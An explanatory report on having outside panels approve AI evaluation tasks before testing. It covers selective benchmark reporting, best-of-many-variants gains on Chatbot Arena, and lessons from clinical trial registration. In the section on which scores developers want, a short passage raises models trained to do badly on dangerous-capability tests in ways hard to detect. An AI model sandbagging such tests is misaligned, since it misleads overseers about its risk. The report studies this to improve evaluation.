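# Independent panels that approve AI evaluation tasks before any model is tested

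## What it means to approve tests before a model is tested

AI companies test their models before release and publish some of the scores. Under prior approval, a panel outside the company decides which test tasks will count before anyone, including the company, has seen how the model does on them. This is meant to stop the company from choosing tests based on the model's results. Clinical medicine and some scientific journals have used related practices for years. In AI, the idea is newer and exists mostly as proposals and partial versions.

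Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. For example, a developer might run 40 candidate tests on a new model, find that it beats its main rival on 14 and loses on 26, and publish 12 of the wins. Every number in the published table would be correct, but readers would still believe that the model wins across the board, because nobody outside the company would know about the other 28 results.

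Suppose an outside panel had named 12 of the 40 before the first run. If its choice were unrelated to how the model would perform, about four of the 12 would be wins on average (12 × 14/40 = 4.2) and about eight would be losses. The developer could still run the other 28 and publish any of those results it liked. But readers would know which 12 results to expect and would notice if one were missing.

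### What the panel approves

A panel approves evaluation items, each of which is one task or question together with the rule for scoring it. In a coding test, an item might be a piece of software with a fault, an instruction to repair it, and a set of automatic checks that the repair must pass. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" to mean only the question or problem. This report includes the scoring rule because a faulty rule can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. In an example from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), the prompt tells the model to sort some records, but the check accepts only a descending order by a second field that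 the prompt never mentions, so a panel that read only the prompt would miss the fault.

A benchmark is a collection of items with a metric that combines their scores into an overall figure. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that a research community has to adopt the items and metric as a common way of comparing methods. An evaluation is the process of running a model on a set of items and reporting the outcome, although many people use "benchmark" and "evaluation" interchangeably. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and invites suggestions for terms that need a standard definition.

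A model's score depends on the harness and on elicitation as well as on the test items. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory, retries and control code through which a model attempts a task. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a model may finish a long task in a harness that keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's best performance, for example by writing better prompts or using more computing. OpenAI cites cybersecurity tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A panel that approves 12 items but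 leaves the harness and the token budget open has therefore left undecided two things that can change the scores.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure abilities that could help cause serious harm, such as planning a biological attack. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that companies cite the results to support important claims about a model's risk.

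### The steps in order

The arrangement has seven steps. A near relative is the sealed exam that Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose for language models.

1. Researchers, subject experts or the developer propose candidate items, each with its scoring rule and a statement of what it should measure. Nobody may have run the model on them yet. A developer that tries 40 items in private and then offers the panel the best 15 has already made the selection.
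2. The panel approves, rejects or revises the items and settles how the scores will combine. Its decision is binding: an approved item counts whatever the model scores on it.
3. The panel seals the approved items and the scoring code. It keeps them from the developer and publishes something that lets outsiders check later that nobody altered them.
4. The developer freezes the model by committing to one version. Otherwise it could enter several versions and keep the best.
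5. An evaluator runs the frozen model on every approved item, with the harness and budget that the plan lays down. Any tuning of prompts happens on separate practice items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of a benchmark's items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported result.
6. The evaluator publishes everything, including refusals and crashed runs. Where the items themselves would help someone do harm, the evaluator can withhold the text and still publish the scores. The developer has no veto, unlike in the contracts described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), under which the company reviews and approves what outside assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy.
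7. The panel amends openly. Some items will turn out to be faulty, and the panel then records what it changed, why, and whether anyone had seen results by that time.

Amendments are likely to be routine. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a machine-learning study that followed a registered plan, reports 147 logged amendments and four defective launches that the researchers halted and reworked. They also kept every negative result. A ban on all changes after approval would have forced them to either stop or report results they knew to be wrong.

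Sealing the test items prevents the panel from adding or dropping tasks to suit or embarrass a model it has come to know, while freezing the model prevents the developer from training it towards tasks it has heard about. The panel does not need access to the model to approve items, so it can do most of its work months ahead. Starting early matters because, as McCaslin and colleagues observe, developers usually write their model reports on aggressive commercial schedules. A panel that began only when the model was ready would be under pressure to approve the items without careful review.

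### Registration, secrecy and audit

Prior approval is distinct from other safeguards, though people often confuse them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three separate reforms: registering the plan, leaving hidden items with independent bodies, and having outsiders assess the design. A developer can adopt any one of them without the others.

Registration means depositing a dated plan before testing, and nobody has to approve the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applied a protocol, deposited in a public registry on 25 March 2026, to six models that came out after that date. The date is good evidence that the researchers did not adjust the protocol to fit those models, but not that the protocol was good. A developer could register 12 easy tests, follow the plan exactly, and publish a table as flattering as the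 one in the opening example.

"Preregistration" sometimes includes approval. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines it as documenting, reviewing and "approving the experiments" before the evaluator brings in the model. That is close to prior approval, but the definition does not specify who approves, so approval by a senior colleague of the evaluator would satisfy it.

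A hidden test set is a set of items that the test's owner withholds from developers so that they cannot train or tune models on them. The main worry is contamination, where test items or close variants reach a model through its training data or through web browsing during the test. NIST has started a programme that scores models on hidden ("blind") data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, keeping items secret does not address who picked them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that interested parties can capture a private benchmark if its procedures are opaque or its owner lacks independence. It proposes protecting the live items while making public who governs the benchmark and how they produce and retire items.

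It also matters who the items are kept secret from. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored 25% on it, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted in a 2025 call for research proposals that OpenAI had run that test itself and had access to the benchmark. The company with the most at stake could therefore see problems that the public could not, though this does not show that it misused the access.

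An audit checks a benchmark's tasks after models have been tested on them. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 existing benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the faulty tasks changed model rankings and raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, by 9.9%. Such audits are valuable, but by then developers have already quoted the scores, and anyone deciding whether to drop a task can look up which models would gain. A panel could do much of the same checking before the first run, because the 25.7% figure comes from a version of the audit that used only the task definitions and grading materials, with no record of any model's attempts.

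### Which score the developer wants

A developer wants high scores on ordinary capability evaluations, because they help sell the model, but low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations, because they help clear it for release. If the 40 tests in the opening example had measured skill at making pathogens more dangerous, a developer inclined to publish selectively would have chosen the 12 on which the model did worst.

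The reversal also affects gaming, which means raising or lowering a score without a matching change in what the test should measure. An unsolvable item lowers a model's score, which makes the model look worse on a coding benchmark but safer on a bioweapons one. Weak elicitation has the same effect. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports that give results only for models with their safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed the safeguards. A developer might go further and train a model to do badly on a particular test. Open Philanthropy listed as an open research question how easily someone could do this in a way that is hard to detect.

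Most documented cases of selective reporting concern ordinary capability scores. McCaslin and colleagues say some of these practices could spread to safety testing, and the incentive is clear enough for a panel to plan for it. A panel that has learned to distrust easy items will tend to make its tests harder, which is sensible when the scores will appear in advertising. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, very hard items can give the developer a low score that means little, since a model may fail them all and still be able to help a novice do harm. Low scores rule out a danger only when the items match the real threat and the elicitation was strong. For some abilities, a developer may have reasons to want both high and low scores. Skill at breaking into computer systems, for example, attracts customers who defend networks but also worries regulators.

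Developers still choose most of the tests they report. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI explains why it decided in February 2026 to stop publishing scores on that benchmark, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. OpenAI gave detailed reasons both times, but a developer was still deciding when tests of its own models should start and stop counting. Omissions are harder to interpret when nobody explains them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU and MATH-500, two older benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered. That may be the whole explanation, but a developer can also leave out a test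 because of its cost or for strategic reasons. Outsiders seldom provide a second score to check against. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that only one party, not always the developer, had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in their collection. It is uncertain how much developers' choice of tests flatters their models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks that it classed as "optimized-for" with ten others, and found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report their scores strategically.

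## How choosing tests after seeing results distorts the picture

Choosing tests after seeing the results can create a lead where none exists. Suppose a developer's model and its main rival can each solve half of all tasks, and the developer compares them on 40 separate tests of 500 items. Chance alone will put the developer's model ahead on about half of the tests. If the developer publishes only the 12 largest leads, readers will see an average advantage of about 3.6 percentage points, even though the models are equally good.

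### Picking the best of several equal versions

A developer can get a similar effect from a single test by entering several versions of its model. A test score is partly luck because the items are only a sample of the possible tasks. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. For a model with a true success rate p on a test of n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 500, it is 2.2 percentage points.

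Suppose the developer tests N equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above its true ability. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest score is about 1.5 standard errors too high with 10 variants and about 2.0 with 27. The table converts these figures into percentage points for models that solve half of the tasks.

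| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess on 500 items | Excess on 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |

The table assumes that the variants' random errors are independent, but variants usually answer the same items, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the 4.5-point excess for 27 variants would fall to 3.2 points.

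*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this kind of gain across 2,047 datasets, using variants that differed only in their seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. The score was AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a classifier that ranks every case correctly. Keeping the best of 10 seeds added 0.016 on average, and keeping the best of 100 added 0.026. The second gain is about 1.6 times the first, consistent with the table (2.5/1.5). The gain shrank on larger datasets. The paper did not test chatbots, but the arithmetic does not depend on the type of model.

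Readers of a model release can seldom tell whether a benchmark gain is larger than chance would produce. Releases do not give confidence intervals with these gains, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). If two models each answer a different set of 500 items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 3.2 points, so a lead of 4.5 points would not be strong evidence even if no one had chosen the test after seeing the results.

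### Picking low scores on safety tests

A developer benefits from low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose a model takes ten independent tests, each with an alarm line, a score above which the developer would have to add safeguards or delay release. If the model has a 30% chance of crossing the line on each test, it will stay below all ten lines 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A developer that chooses which tests to report after seeing the results needs only three reassuring results to fill a short safety report, and it will have at least three 99.8% of the time. If a panel had named three tests beforehand, the model would have stayed below the line on all three 34% of the time (0.7³).

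Real tests are rarely independent. The middle row of the next table shows the case where all ten tests give the same result half the time and independent results the other half, which makes the correlation between any two tests 0.5.

| How the tests are related | All ten stay below the line | Three tests named in advance stay below | Developer can find three below afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 34% | 99.8% |
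| Correlation of 0.5 | 36% | 52% | 85% |
| Always the same result | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The more closely tests agree, the less a developer gains by choosing among them after seeing the results. If they always agree, the choice makes no difference, but running ten tests is then no more informative than running one. Having a panel choose the tests in advance therefore matters most when credible tests disagree.

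Models that score well on one ordinary capability benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a single capability number to each model and used it to predict the model's scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on average. However, that figure comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. The ten best models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, on a scale where the leading models advance by 0.55 units a year, so a benchmark's peculiarities can easily change which of them comes first. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A company choosing between those two benchmarks after seeing the results could pick the one that favours its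 own models.

Less is known about how closely dangerous-capability tests agree, or how often developers choose among them after seeing scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers varied considerably in how they reported tests of chemical and biological risk, but this does not prove that they chose tests based on the scores. It recommends that developers describe the results that would have led them to a different conclusion. If developers wrote this down before testing, they would find it harder to explain away such results.

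### Chatbot Arena and the 27 private variants

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into scores. Each AI model gets a strength π, and the probability that model i beats model j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A model that leads another by 50 points on the leaderboard is expected to win about 57% of the votes between them.

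Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The public data left out private tests, in which a company enters an unreleased model under a code name. To find them, the researchers collected another 5,800 contests from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. They also found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

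These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months also included a major launch by Meta, so the figures are a poor guide to which companies generally test most heavily. But companies could see the scores of all their private variants and publish only the score of the one they released.

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit in two ways. First, they simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points more than a single entry would. (A summary box in the same version of the paper still gives an older, larger figure of about 100 points for 10 variants.) Then they entered real models from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored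 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The experiment with identical copies shows how much luck can affect a rank, but not how much a company gains on average. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 points is unsurprising. The researchers also tested only one pair, to limit how much of the volunteers' time they used.

The leaderboard's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it would fade as new votes came in. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that when a company tests many variants, the original simulation did not separate picking a lucky variant from picking a better one. The operators regarded only the first as bias, since helping people find the best model is part of a benchmark's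 job.

The arithmetic supports the operators if luck is the only factor. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. The gain in the researchers' simulation is larger, at 50 points, because its variants differ in true skill, so part of that gain is real.

However, even a real gain can make a comparison between companies unfair. In another simulation by the researchers, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its maker could test many variants while the rival entered only one. The winning variant may also be better only at pleasing Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose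 from 23.5% to 49.9% on a set of prompts taken from Arena. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, so it did not show what would happen on the live leaderboard.

Private testing also gave companies more of this data. When the researchers used three private variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

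The two sides also disagreed about whether the arrangement was secret. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025. Readers would not have learned from public rules how many variants a company had tested to get a given score.

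A separate problem with Llama 4 was that the version Meta entered on the leaderboard was not the one it offered for download. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The operators have since changed several rules:

- After the dispute, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a "provisional" label for companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.
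- According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" label followed on 18 September 2025. It applies to any model that had an anonymous test before its release, however many variants the company tried.
- Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

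New votes correct well for luck, since a variant that was lucky in the first round is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. This correction matters because a rating can now settle after as few as 1,000 votes, at which point the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would be about 22 points too high. But under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. The researchers had instead asked for every private score to be published permanently and for a limit of, for example, three variants at a time.

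### Benchmarks that model releases leave out

The evidence about benchmark tables in model releases is less direct, but it shows that developers have many tests to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 releases by six companies between October 2025 and October 2026 and found results from 26 different public coding benchmarks. That count treats different versions of a benchmark as one and excludes the companies' internal tests. A developer reporting five of the 26 could choose among 65,780 combinations.

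Developers also change which benchmarks they use over time. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected 52 benchmarks from the official publications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Once a company's models scored highly on a benchmark, the company tended to use it less often or drop it in later releases. On 27 of the 52, at least one of the companies had reached 80% accuracy. The three companies had so few benchmarks in common that their models were difficult to compare.

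Even when a company drops a benchmark only because its models have mastered it, the omission can affect comparisons with weaker rivals. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that Indian models show their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, the two benchmarks with no scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A buyer therefore cannot compare the Indian models directly with these leading models on the tests where the Indian models do best.

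Organisations that test the same model on the same measure often report different scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had done so, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The comparison does not establish that developers' own scores were higher, and the threshold does not account for chance. Differences in settings could explain many of the gaps, but readers usually cannot check. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained only 16.6% of them.

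*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports the most direct statistical test of whether developers choose benchmarks that flatter their models, and it found no significant effect. Models' estimated abilities were only 0.12 units higher on the "optimized-for" benchmarks than on the others, equal to two or three months of progress at the leading edge. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced gaps that large fairly often (the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37). However, a benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had published a score on it even once, so the test could easily miss a developer that reported a benchmark for one model and left it out for the next.

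The evidence that developers widely cherry-pick benchmarks is weaker than the evidence against private variants. Developers have the opportunity and the incentive, and they often change their tables, but the studies do not separate self-serving omissions from ordinary updating. Doing so would require the results of tests that developers ran but never published.

### Academic papers that test outdated models

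Much independent research tests models that better ones have already overtaken, which limits its use as a check on developers' scores. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. They compared the tested models with the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

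The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full said when the tests took place, and the researchers had to estimate many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the papers available in full on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether it was on.

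*Frontier Lag* measures which models academics tested, so it is not evidence that AI companies choose flattering tests. Testing older models probably makes AI look weaker than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor do not accuse anyone of bad faith, and they mention slow publication and lack of access to newer models as possible causes. They did not repeat the experiments on better models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. In tests for dangerous capabilities, an outdated model could give false reassurance, just as a developer's choice of easy tests could. Even a panel that approved excellent items would not prevent this unless someone also specified which model to test.

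### Which choices a panel would remove

A developer or researcher can influence a published result by choosing the tasks, variants, runs, settings and what to publish. Cruz and Aji argue that sealed tasks, a standard harness and a frozen model each leave a gap when used alone. The table shows what a panel would achieve if it fixed only the tasks.

| Choice | How it can distort the result | Would fixing the tasks remove it? |
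|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Reporting only the tests that went well | Yes, for the approved results |
| Variants | Testing many versions and keeping the best score | No. The developer must commit to one version first |
| Runs | Repeating a test and keeping the best run | No. The plan must set the number of runs and how to combine them |
| Settings | Changing prompts, tools or computing budget until the score suits | No. The plan must set these too |
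| Publication | Withholding an unwelcome result | Partly. Readers would notice the gap, but only a duty to publish would fill it |

On safety tests, the same choices work in the other direction, with the developer keeping the worst variant or the weakest run.

A panel can also reduce the benefit of testing many variants by deciding how the scores combine. If it approves 12 tests of 500 items each and counts only the overall average, that average covers 6,000 items. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 1.3 points too high, compared with 4.5 points on a single test. This works only if the same variant takes all 12 tests, because a developer that could enter a different variant for each one would still gain about 4.5 points on every test.

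## Registering the plan without outside approval

Instead of using a panel, a developer could register its plan before testing. Clinical researchers have registered trials this way for about 25 years, so most of the evidence on how well it works comes from medicine.

### How trial registration works

A 1997 US law called for a national registry of clinical trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened around 2000. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) reports that researchers in most fields other than cancer made little use of it at first. Use rose after late 2005, when a group of medical journals made registration a condition of publication. A 2007 act created the legal duty to post results, and rules from 2017 clarified it, according to Tidmarsh in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research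 Integrity*.

Under these rules, a drug trial goes through five steps:

1. At the outset, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) enters its purpose, design, eligibility criteria and locations. It also names the outcomes, meaning the things the trial will measure. The main conclusion rests on the primary outcome, such as deaths within five years. Secondary outcomes carry less weight.
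2. The registry publishes the entry with its date. The sponsor can edit the entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions.
3. The sponsor runs the trial.
4. Within a year of completing it, the sponsor submits summary results, together with the statistical analysis plan and the full protocol, which is the detailed plan for the trial.
5. The National Library of Medicine, which maintains the registry, puts the submission through a quality review.

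The registry never decides whether the sponsor chose good outcomes. A sponsor can register a trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative, run it and post the results without breaking any of these rules.

The registry entry is also only a summary of the protocol, and the two do not always match. *Discrepancies in endpoints between clinical trial protocols and clinical trial registration* (Serpas, Raghav and colleagues, 2018) compared them for 71 cancer trials published in 2012. The primary outcomes differed in only 4 trials, but the secondary outcomes differed in 45. Across the trials, 84 secondary outcomes appeared in a protocol but not in the registry, and 48 of those were reported in the published papers. A reader who checked the papers against the registry alone would have mistaken those 48 for late additions. Readers would have the same difficulty if an AI developer registered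 only the names of its benchmarks, because they would need the items, scoring rules and test settings to tell which results were planned.

### How many sponsors post their results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rules that require certain clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to fall under these rules and had passed their deadline. On 30 March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

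Compliance was once much worse. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 13.4% of the 13,327 trials it covered, which ended between January 2008 and August 2012, had reported results within 12 months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the FDA's analysis also counts results that arrived late. Tidmarsh, who headed the FDA's drug centre, reports that posting improved after the 2017 rules. Large companies generally do better than academic medical centres, probably because they have departments that deal with regulators full time.

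The FDA has strong enforcement powers but has used them sparingly. According to its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page, the agency first sends a warning called a Pre-Notice, then a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and then imposes fines. FDA slides list fines of up to $10,000 a day once 30 days have passed without a correction. An undated paper by UAEM, a campaign group, stated that the agency had never fined anyone and had issued only five formal notices, although the notices had usually worked. More recently, Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported letters sent to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

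Outside pressure seems to have had a small effect. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign targeting 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. UAEM did not compare them with sponsors it had left alone, so the gain may have had other causes.

Europe has a similar problem. The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) confirms that an EU regulation that took effect in 2022 obliges sponsors to post results. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the trials in the first study of compliance met the requirements in full and on time. Some sponsors posted nothing, some uploaded summaries with no participant numbers or no data on the primary outcome,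 and some blacked out the data. National regulators can penalise sponsors, but none appeared to have fined a company when TranspariMED published *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*.

Registration did make these gaps visible. The FDA could write to 2,200 sponsors because it had a list of trials and could see which ones lacked results. But a public list of missing results has not been enough to make sponsors supply them, even when the law requires it. Nobody has a comparable list of the tests that AI developers have run.

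### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Evidence that registration changes what researchers report comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Investigators had registered none of the earlier trials before publication and all of the later ones.

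Kaplan and Irvin suggest that investigators used to measure many things and then present the most successful one as the main result. Registration would have stopped this by making them name a primary outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to present those findings as their main results, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the rate before 2000.

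Some of those 12 benefits may have been luck. If a drug has no effect and investigators test it on 12 independent outcomes, they have about a 26% chance of finding a significant benefit on at least one (1 − 0.975¹²). The 12 trials show how often investigators could have reported a benefit by choosing among outcomes, but not that investigators in the earlier trials did this.

The timing fits less well. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its investigators had registered it before publication, even if the trial had begun years earlier. Eighteen of the 25 later trials have a start year before 2000, and only one of those 18 found a benefit. The start year is the year of the earliest funding, so some of these trials may have enrolled their first patients later. But 11 had funding by 1995, well before the registry opened, and none of the 11 found a benefit. Registration cannot have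 influenced how those investigators designed their trials, though it may have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end if they registered before seeing how each treatment group had fared.

A change in what investigators measured does not explain the drop either. The primary outcome was an indirect measure, such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, in 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones. Drugs often shift such measures more easily than they prevent heart attacks. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or other clinical events, the share with a benefit also fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

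Deaths from all causes provide another check, because investigators can't easily redefine death. If treatments were as good as before and only the reporting had become stricter, about the same share of trials should have found that the treatment reduced deaths. Of the earlier trials, 24 reported total deaths, and 5 of those found a significant reduction. Of the 25 later trials, one or none did, depending on how PREVENT is counted. PREVENT, which tested a treatment for blood clots, was stopped early. Kaplan and Irvin's table lists it as a benefit, although the recorded deaths showed no significant difference.

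Kaplan and Irvin's test found no significant change in mortality results (p = 0.286, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time). But the test compares the 5 of 30 earlier trials that showed a mortality benefit with 1 of 25 later ones, so it counts trials with no usable mortality result as showing no benefit. When the earlier group is limited to the 24 trials that reported deaths, Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives p = 0.10 if PREVENT counts as a benefit and 0.02 if it does not. The mortality results are therefore weak evidence that something besides reporting changed. But when Kaplan and Irvin pooled the trials in each period, they found no overall effect on deaths in either period, so the older treatments may not have been much better on average.

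Kaplan and Irvin considered several other causes. Investigators used placebos about as often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials), so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the decline. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. NHLBI staff also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. This matters for the case for a panel, because a funder that helps design a trial does more than file a plan. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the decline. Registration may well have contributed, but it can't account for the whole fall from 57% to 8%, which was too large and came too early for many of the trials.

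### Checking published papers against the plan

Registration can expose a switched outcome only if someone compares the paper with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they found the last set of outcomes dated before the trial began, using the protocol if one was public and the registry entry if not, and searched the paper for each outcome. If the paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported. Each trial took one to seven hours to check.

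Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 extra outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared extra outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
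|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 (online only) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

The 87% figure includes minor faults as well as serious ones. A paper would count if it left out one of a dozen secondary outcomes or added an unplanned measurement date. More worryingly, 19% of the trials had at least one primary outcome that the paper did not report at all. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies looked at whether switching outcomes helped produce significant results, and found that it did in half of the trials.

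All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that requires authors to declare changes to their outcomes. Some editors still defended the papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

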